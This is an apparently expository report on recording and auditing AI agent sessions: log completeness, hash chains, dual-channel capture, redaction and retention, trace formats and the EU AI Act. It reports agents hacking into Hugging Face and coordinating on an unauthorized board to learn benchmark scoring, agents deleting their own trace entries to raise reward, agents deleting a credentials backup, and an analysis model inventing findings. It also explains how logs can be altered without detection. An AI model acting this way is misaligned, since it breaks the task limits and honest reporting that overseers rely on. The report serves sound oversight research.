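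LEDGER's bottom layer is a copy of the session's messages, tool calls and results, which a program extracts by fixed rules. A model builds the rest, including the links between claims and evidence, and it can get them wrong. A missing link might mean the agent never tested something, or the model overlooked the test. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records and the steps of the graph's construction visible. They demonstrate the system on two sessions, so it isn't yet clear how often the links are wrong or whether reviewers find more problems with the graph than without it.

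### What investigators could learn from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually large audit of their conduct. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorized message board where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files.

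These records let the investigators reconstruct the order of events and trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the benchmark was scored. The message board alone would have been much weaker evidence of what individual agents knew when they acted.

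The investigators also used the two sets of records to check for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and the agents had also communicated in other places.

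At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting them this way made them a poor basis for estimating how many agents used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for use of the board. The two sets overlapped.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A timestamp on every tool call would have made estimation unnecessary.

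Transcripts alone couldn't answer other questions. The investigators couldn't test what the main model involved would do in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

The investigators also couldn't read most of the material themselves, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read it instead, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

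GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule this out. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the model for much of their account, so they are less confident in their findings than they would be if the incident were small enough for people to read the full record.

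## Whether the record itself can be trusted

METR's investigators compared their transcripts with the message board because they couldn't assume that either was complete. Anyone who relies on a log has to ask whether it is complete (nothing relevant is missing), authentic (nobody has altered it since the recorder wrote it) and faithful (each entry matches what happened).

A log can be authentic and faithful but incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. If the agent sent the fourth, the log is incomplete, even though it is authentic and its three entries are faithful.

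The Claude Code session log that named the wrong model for 60 requests covered every request, and there is no sign that anyone altered it, but it wasn't faithful. If an engineer correctly fills in a lost entry from memory, the log is complete and faithful but not authentic, and a later reader can't tell the repair from a forgery.

An entry can also be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that includes a database call but not the query or the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Which entries are relevant depends on the question. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, planted faults in 120 runs, such as a user's constraint that disappeared during compaction. They could trace 16.7% of the faults to the right step from a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3% when they also had records of compaction, memory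 and rollbacks. However, they had designed those records with such faults in mind.

An auditor tests whether log entries are faithful by looking for evidence of each logged event elsewhere. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor starts from another source, such as the gateway's deliveries, and looks for each item in the log. Reading the log carefully can't replace the second test, because a reader won't notice a missing entry.

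### Who writes the log

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can't establish a claim such as "a person approved every email". The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs them. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the claim is true. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed logs are also the same. Refuting the claim takes only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete approval log with no approval for it.

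*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that some command-line agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify. A separate program should therefore write the record somewhere the agent can't reach, such as another machine that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked, and also without being asked when deletion raised their reward.

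In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes the log entries, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The entries go to a store that the agent can't modify. This protects the log from the agent, but not from a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store.

A record kept outside the harness can expose errors in the harness's own log. Zhao reports that *Hearsay*, a September 2026 preprint, introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a harness's own log. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

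### Recording through two channels

In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran four coding agents about 7,500 times on harmless requests to see whether they did more than the user had asked. One request was to tidy a folder that contained the only backup of some production credentials, and three of the four agents deleted the backup. An agent would have looked careful if the log had missed the deletion, so the researchers recorded every run through two channels.

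One channel is a shim, a small program that intercepts shell commands such as `rm` and `git` and logs each one's time, arguments and folder. The other is the agent's event stream, in which the harness lists each tool call.

The shim doesn't record the agent's built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, because these don't go through the shell. The event stream includes those tools but records each shell call as a single action. If the agent runs a script, `clean.sh`, that deletes 12 files, the event stream contains one call to run the script, while the shim logs the `rm` commands inside it.

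Neither channel records some actions. If a Python script deletes files through Python's own functions, the event stream contains only the command that started the script, and there is no `rm` for the shim to intercept. Qu and colleagues also hashed the files before and after each run, which shows that a file has disappeared but not which action removed it. In their limitations section, they restrict the verdicts to actions that pass through the shim, so the study is more useful for learning how to combine channels than for judging how much the second one adds.

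Other tools record activity in the operating system's kernel, which handles every program's requests to open files or use the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines kernel events with the traffic between the agent and its model. Kernel events alone don't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from one writing a malicious program, and model traffic alone doesn't show what a shell command did. AgentSight links the two mainly by following the processes that the agent starts and looking for actions within half a second of a reply. It slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average.

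Those links break if the agent schedules a job for later, because the system's scheduler starts the job, perhaps an hour after the agent has exited. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach a label to each file the agent writes, and a process that later opens the file inherits the label. They used this to trace a delayed network connection back to the model call that led to it. Their tool added 4.5–8.0% to running time. They tested only two such cases and haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing.

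### When two logs lose the same actions

A second log is less useful if it fails at the same time as the first. Theodoro studied this with a method that biologists use to count animals they haven't seen. If two logs lose entries independently, the overlap between them gives an estimate of what both missed:

```
actions in neither log ≈ (only in log A × only in log B) / (in both logs)
```

With 10 actions only in log A, 20 only in log B and 100 in both, about two are missing from both.

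Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions of 316 to 353 actions each and made the programs that forward the two logs crash and restart together. Estimates from the two logs were too low by 54 actions on average, and the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Each crash had removed many of the same actions from both logs, so the surviving entries overlapped well and little seemed to be missing.

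Theodoro then compared the two logs with a record of the system's final state, including outgoing messages. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300. The test used only one setup, but its result is a good reason to choose channels that don't depend on the same component, because two logs that pass through the same server can be lost together.

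How the entries are matched also matters. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the interval contained the true number 94.6% of the time when entries were matched by exact identifiers, but only 40.1% when they were matched by what each action did. An agent may do the same thing twice, so two similar entries may record different actions.

### A hash chain with four entries

With separate hashes for each prompt, someone could replace a text and its hash together. A hash chain makes this harder because each hash also depends on the one before it:

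```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)
```

Here r_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. In an invented run, the log might be:

```
r1   start run, model = claude-sonnet-4-6   h1 = H(h0, r1)
r2   run tests, exit status 1               h2 = H(h1, r2)
r3   edit price.py                          h3 = H(h2, r3)
r4   delete backup.sql, exit status 0       h4 = H(h3, r4)
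```

Suppose someone changes the exit status in entry 2 to 0. An auditor who recomputes h2 gets a different value from the stored one. Replacing the stored h2 doesn't hide the change, because the recorder calculated h3 from the old h2. To make the chain consistent again, the forger has to recompute h2, h3 and h4, which anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do. The new h4 will differ from the original, so an auditor can detect the change with a copy of the original h4 kept where the forger couldn't reach it.

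Someone could hide the deletion of the backup by cutting off entry 4, without recalculating anything. The first three entries would still form a valid chain, so an auditor with only the file couldn't tell that there had been a fourth. An auditor who also had a separate copy of h4 could see that the chain ends too early.

Now suppose that entry 1 was false from the start because another company's model handled the run. The recorder hashed the wrong name when it wrote the entry, so every hash is correct, and the separate copy of h4 matches too. The chain is evidence only that the entry hasn't changed since it was written. To find the error, the auditor needs another source, such as the gateway's routing log.

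| What happened | Checking the file alone | Checking against a separate copy of h4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed entry 2 | detected | detected |
| Someone changed entry 2 and recomputed the later hashes | not detected | detected |
| Someone cut off entry 4 | not detected | detected |
| Entry 1 was false when the recorder wrote it | not detected | not detected |
| The recorder never logged an action | not detected | not detected |

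A saved hash doesn't protect entries that come after it, so the recorder has to send out new hashes regularly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes publishing a hash on a public blockchain, for example after every 100 events. At one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries undetected. A timestamping service can hold the hashes instead if everyone involved has agreed to trust it.

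Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a plain hash chain on a log of 10,000 events. It caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed those at the end, because each entry stored only the hash of the previous one. Hashing the entries in batches as well caught those too. The researchers don't promise that the log is complete, and they warn that nobody can trust entries written after an intruder takes over the machine. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise limits NovaFabric's guarantee to what its recorder observed.

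Hash-chained logs need so little extra time and storage that overhead is a poor reason to leave out the chain. Shah and Kathrotia cite Bindschaedler and colleagues' figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, a session with 59 tool calls, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, would need less than 3 milliseconds and about 30 kilobytes. Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event in the same test, so hashing accounts for only part of the total. The test used artificial events, and full prompts and outputs need far more space. Shah and Kathrotia's own recorder had similar overhead, with median times of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds depending on the type of event, and an average of 524 bytes per event.

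### Marking what is missing

Numbering the entries makes some gaps visible. *Right to History* (2026) requires a valid log to have consecutive sequence numbers, so a log that jumps from 17 to 19 is missing an entry. This check works only if a program assigns each number before the entry can get lost. If the recorder numbers entries as it writes them, an action that never reached the recorder leaves no gap. Losing the last few entries leaves no gap either, so each run should end with an entry that gives the total number of entries.

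Theodoro also simulated losses from a numbered log. When entries disappeared one at a time, an interval estimated from the gaps in the numbering contained the true number of actions 94.4% of the time. When one action in twenty bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, this fell to 0.2%.

A coverage record lists what a program could and couldn't capture. When Kim and colleagues' LEDGER converts a Codex transcript into its own format, it adds coverage records for rows that are missing or unfamiliar. Without them, an update to Codex could add a new type of row that would be left out of the audit without any warning. LEDGER also keeps the original transcript, because the hooks it uses may not intercept every tool call.

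Missing data within an entry needs a marker too. AgentLoupe has flags called `truncated` and `bytes_lost` for messages it captured only in part. A log with explicit markers might look like this:

```
17   Bash   npm test   exit status 1   saved 4,210 of 61,880 bytes   truncated=true
18   GAP    recorder down 14:02:11 to 14:02:49   entries lost: unknown
19   Read   notes.txt  saved 0 of 0 bytes   truncated=false
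```

A reader can tell from entry 19 that the file was empty and that no output was lost. Text removed on purpose, such as a password, should have a different marker from text lost by accident. A crashed recorder can't write a gap marker until it restarts. If the recorder writes a short entry every minute while it's working, a reader can tell a quiet period from a crash.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that records are hardest to keep complete when the system is under stress. Several published designs let the agent carry on when logging fails. A stricter harness could run each tool call only after saving an entry for it, but then a logging outage would stop the agent. Saving the entry first can also leave a record of an action that never happened, for example if a program that approves tool calls logs an approval and then crashes before passing it on. This is another reason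 to log the end of each call separately.

A gap can also change what an auditor should conclude. In another of Zhao's invented cases, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the firm's approval log, and no surviving record contains an approval for one email from that hour. An auditor who knows about the gap should report that the evidence can't establish whether the email was approved. If nobody had marked the gap, the missing approval would look like a violation.

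## Storage, secrets and access

Some gaps in a record are deliberate, because engineers shorten, redact or delete transcripts to save space and to protect passwords, personal data and private code.

### The same conversation thirty times

Suppose a run makes 59 model calls and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first prompt has 2,000 tokens, the second has 4,000 and the last has 118,000. A log that saves every prompt in full holds:

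```
2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 59) = 2,000 × (59 × 60 / 2) = 3,540,000 tokens
```

A log that saves each new piece of text once holds 59 pieces of 2,000 tokens, or 118,000 tokens. A log that saves the full prompt of every call is 30 times as large. Doubling the number of calls doubles the smaller log but roughly quadruples the larger one. If every prompt also begins with 20,000 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions, the larger log grows to 4.72 million tokens and the smaller to 138,000.

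The smaller log can still reproduce every prompt exactly if it stores each piece under its hash and keeps each call's settings and ordered list of hashes. With p1, p2 and so on in place of the hashes, the lists might look like this:

```
call 1    p1
call 2    p1 p2
call 3    p1 p2 p3
...
call 35   p1 s1        (s1 is the summary from compaction)
```

To rebuild call 3, an engineer fetches the three pieces and joins them in order. Nothing is missing, because the recorder skipped only text it had already saved. The engineer can check the result against a hash of the whole request, which is saved with each list.

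The lists take up space too. With one hash per piece, the 59 calls need 1,770 hashes of 64 characters each, about a quarter as much text as the conversation. A list can be shorter if it refers to the previous call's list and includes only the changes.

A recorder designed on the assumption that each prompt extends the last one will rebuild prompts incorrectly after compaction. If the recorder changes the text before saving it, for example by reordering the fields of a tool call, the rebuilt prompt may mean the same thing but won't match the original. Losing one piece also does more damage than it would in the larger log, because without p1 an engineer can't fully rebuild any of the calls above. Deleting a session requires care too, because it may share pieces with a session that should be kept.

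For a small team, the cost of disk space is a weak reason to discard prompts. The 54.9 billion input tokens in TraceLab, from 43 developers, would take up about 220 gigabytes at four characters per token, even with every repeat included, and would fit on one ordinary disk. A platform with millions of sessions has a bigger storage problem, but storing each piece of text only once solves most of it. The contents of the prompts are harder to deal with than their size.

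### Keys, customers and code

An agent fixing a database connection may print the configuration file, including the password. If it does this after call 5, the password is in the prompts of calls 6 to 59, and a log of full prompts contains it 54 times. An agent checking a query may print customers' names and addresses. Agents also copy private code into the transcript when they read files that contain it.

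Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often credentials end up in agent transcripts. They examined every transcript from Copilot's agent mode on one developer's workstation, covering 45 sessions from April to October 2026. They searched for strings in the format of GitHub, AWS and Slack tokens, for private keys, and for lines that assign a password. The search matched 1,326 of 102,233 records, in 16 of the sessions.

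The number of actual secrets is much smaller than the number of matches. Only 208 of the 1,326 matches were high-confidence tokens, and these were five distinct tokens repeated many times. Some of the other matches may be harmless lines of code. The repetition is still a problem. Only 44 matches were in the developer's own prompts, while 654 were in the agent's messages and 628 in the arguments of its tool calls, so a filter on the prompts alone would have missed 97% of them. The count has no category for tool output, so a transcript that also stores what commands print could contain more.

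Khan and K S published their scripts and aggregate results but withheld the transcripts because these are a private working history and contain secrets. They wrote that the owner must replace the exposed credentials before anyone uses the collection more widely.

Withholding the transcripts protects the developer but makes the study's results harder to check. A main finding is that in an estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code, it ran no independent check after its last edit. The estimate relies on rules for recognizing a check, and successive revisions of those rules lowered the uncorrected figure from 42.1% to 25.1%. The first author found mistakes in the rules by reading the agents' tool calls. In one case, the rules had counted copying a script to a server as running it. Outsiders can run the study's scripts on their own transcripts, but they can't search the original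 transcripts for further mistakes in the rules.

### What each remedy destroys

| Remedy | What it destroys | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction during recording | The removed text, permanently, including anything removed by mistake | Secrets that the filter doesn't recognize |
| Placeholders | The original values, but not where each one appeared | Secrets that the filter doesn't recognize, and clues in the surrounding text |
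| Metadata only | All prompts, replies and tool output | When and how people work |
| Encryption with limited access | Nothing, unless someone loses the key | Everything, to anyone with access |
| Timed deletion | Everything, after the deadline | Everything, until the deadline |

Giving each secret its own placeholder can help an engineer find a fault that plain redaction would hide. Suppose an agent reads the production key from one file and then uses the test key from another. If the recorder replaces both with `[REDACTED]`, they look the same. If it writes `<API_KEY_1>` and `<API_KEY_2>`, the engineer can see that the agent switched keys. But if the fault was a stray space at the end of the right key, the engineer can't see it in either version.

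A hash can serve as a placeholder, but a plain hash gives little protection to a short value. Anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit PINs and look for the match. Adding random text, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret.

Redaction also affects integrity checks and replay. If the recorder removes secrets before computing the hashes, the log passes its integrity check, but the hashes cover the edited text rather than what the model received. If someone removes a secret later, the hashes no longer match. A replay program that compares new requests with recorded ones has to replace secrets the same way in both.

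Khan and K S chose to store metadata in their own system, Soei. It drops prompts, messages, commands and tool output before saving anything, and replaces file paths with salted hashes. The resulting log was 20% of the size of the original transcripts, and the search for credentials found none in it. However, the log would not have been enough for their own audit, because the first author discovered that a copied script had never run by looking at the commands, which Soei omits by default.

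Encrypting a transcript preserves its full text, so its confidentiality depends on who holds the keys. If each session has its own key, destroying that key makes the transcript unreadable, including in backups. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting a reference to it in the monitoring log. Someone who watches a dashboard for errors then doesn't need permission to read prompts.

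Timed deletion works badly when people discover problems late. The Soei data include 292 cases in which one session read a file that another session had last changed, with a median gap of 8.8 days. A seven-day limit would have deleted the record of the earlier change in more than half of these cases. Claude Code's 30-day default would have preserved more of these records. One developer's habits are a poor basis for a company's policy, but a company can measure the same gap in its own logs before choosing a deadline.

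### Keeping less and keeping everything

People who want to keep less transcript data can accept that transcripts are useful. They argue mainly from data minimisation, the principle of collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Possible future usefulness is not a specific purpose. A customer whose address appears in a tool's output doesn't benefit when the developer can debug more easily, and probably doesn't know that the copy exists.

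They also point to the risk of a breach, because a collection of transcripts puts keys, code and customer records from many systems in one place. A thief who gets into it may not need to break into those systems. Unlike deleted text, encrypted text can still leak if someone steals the key or misuses their access.

Developers have their own reasons to object. A transcript shows what they didn't know, how they phrased their questions and how long they were away. Khan and K S counted 195 occasions on which the developer came back after more than 30 minutes, with a median absence of 150 minutes. A manager could measure such absences from a log that contains only metadata.

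The argument for keeping everything is that discarded text cannot be recovered if it later turns out to matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends keeping an unaltered source record, from which programs can build and rebuild smaller records for particular uses. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, add that a reviewer cannot ask an agent about a change after its session ends, as they could ask a human colleague months later.

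The two sides can agree on several measures. Live credentials are the easiest case, since the characters of a key rarely explain a failure. The recorder can replace them with numbered placeholders before saving anything, and the team can rotate any key the recorder misses. Prompts and outputs can be kept in a restricted store for a few weeks, and metadata for longer. An engineer can postpone deletion for runs under investigation. A small random sample of apparently successful runs should also be kept longer, for audits. A written rule that managers may not use the records to assess developers would meet part of the privacy objection.

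This arrangement doesn't fully satisfy either side. If someone discovers a failure a year later, the full text will be gone. For a few weeks, the store will also contain personal data that a strict reading of minimisation would have kept out. A hospital and a team that works only on public code could reasonably choose different deletion deadlines, and the hospital might decide not to save tool output at all.

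### What researchers should publish

Researchers have a stronger reason to share transcripts, because other people need to check their results. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out what 22 researchers think such studies should report. It cites a review of 85 conference papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

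The guidelines distinguish interaction logs from runtime traces. An interaction log contains the prompts and responses that a person could observe, including the points where a user approved or rejected an agent's action. A runtime trace contains each tool call, with its arguments, result and place in the sequence, and lists the instruction files, skills and subagents the run used. With both, a reader can tell whether a configured rule was loaded.

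Publishing both records in full is generally a recommendation ("should"). Most of the requirements ("must") concern how researchers handle the records. They must anonymize personal details, replace proprietary code with placeholders and mark what they changed. If they publish a tool's own format, such as Claude Code's session files, they must describe it and give the tool's version. They must also acknowledge anything a commercial product kept hidden.

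The rule is stricter for research on how people use language models, especially commercial tools. Researchers must publish full interaction logs unless the logs could identify anonymous participants or reveal confidential information, in which case they must at least summarize the prompts and responses. When they can't release complete traces, they should offer anonymized or representative ones. Khan and K S list no sample transcripts among their published materials, although a few sessions without secrets might have let readers test the classifier.

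A study can follow most of this advice without a per-call transcript. Baltes and colleagues define a session trace broadly enough to include every prompt the model received, but for agents they specifically request the exchanges with people and the tool calls. Neither shows exactly what remained in the prompt after compaction. They also advise reviewers to treat missing traces as a minor revision in most cases, which limits the guidelines' force.

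### Three shared formats

A shared format lets one program read logs from several agents. Baltes and colleagues prefer open formats and suggest OpenTelemetry's where it fits. Its conventions, which are still in development, make recording content opt-in, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules. A researcher who keeps the default settings will therefore publish a trace with no prompts, replies or tool results.

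With content capture turned on, OpenTelemetry comes closest to a per-call transcript. Its input field holds the messages sent to the model in that call, in order, and separate fields hold the system instructions and tool definitions. The record therefore repeats the conversation at every call, like the 3.54-million-token log. Programs may filter or shorten the messages. The field for a tool's result covers only successful tool calls, as in Claude Code's traces.

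The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) routinely stores content. Each step contains a message and, for an agent's step, any tool calls and their results, according to Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*. Harbor, a framework for running agents, produces these files automatically for Claude Code, Codex and several others. Other software may not produce them automatically. For example, NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* describes an exporter that writes nothing until a developer enables it and omits tool definitions unless the developer supplies them.

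ATIF is a session log that saves space by recording each step once. An optional field stores the exact prompt of each call as a list of token IDs. Filling in that field brings back the repetition between prompts, and a reader needs the model's tokenizer to turn the IDs into text.

Converting a log to a shared format can also lose information. According to Harbor's *Loading trajectories*, an agent's own session file loads without loss, but only into the same agent, while Harbor can convert an ATIF file for a different agent. An engineer who may want to resume a session should keep the original file as well.

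Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a format that links agent sessions to the commits they produce. When someone commits code, a program signs a statement that names the commit and lists the hash of every session log behind it. A reviewer can then trace a suspicious commit back to its sessions. The proposal doesn't report any results from using the format.

They want each session log to be as complete as the harness can make it, including prompts, reasoning, replies, tool arguments and results. But they require only identifiers, the harness's name and version, and at least one event with a type and a time. The event's text and the model's name are optional.

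| Format | Full content by default | Exact input of each model call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | No | Yes, if someone turns it on and nothing shortens it |
| ATIF | Yes, in software that writes it by default | Only in an optional field |
| Agentic process evidence | Expected, but not required | Not among the listed events |

In the JFrog design, the signed statement survives if a company has to delete a log that contains personal data. The company can still show which sessions led to a commit, though not what happened in them. But the statement must name an accountable person by login or email address, and nobody can remove that name without invalidating the signature. A pseudonym, with the real name in a separate file that the company can delete, would reduce this problem.

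### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). A coding agent doesn't come under this duty merely because it writes software.

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields listed in the Act's Annex III. Software development is not on the list. A system can also be high-risk as part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a machine. In that case it matters whether the system has a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains in its introduction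 that systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience do not count as having one. An ordinary coding agent fits that description.

The duty doesn't yet apply to anyone. The amendment moved its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Kainan and Hershman explain that once the duty applies, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

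Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't explicitly require complete prompts and replies. It gives a detailed list only for certain biometric systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 12*, these must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't satisfy the Article for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight.

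If a company uses a coding agent to build recruitment software, that software may need to log its own decisions once the rules apply. Kainan and Hershman point out that this requirement doesn't automatically extend to the coding agent. Employment is one of the listed fields, however, so if a company had an AI system read its developers' transcripts and rate their performance, that system might be high-risk even though the coding agent was not.
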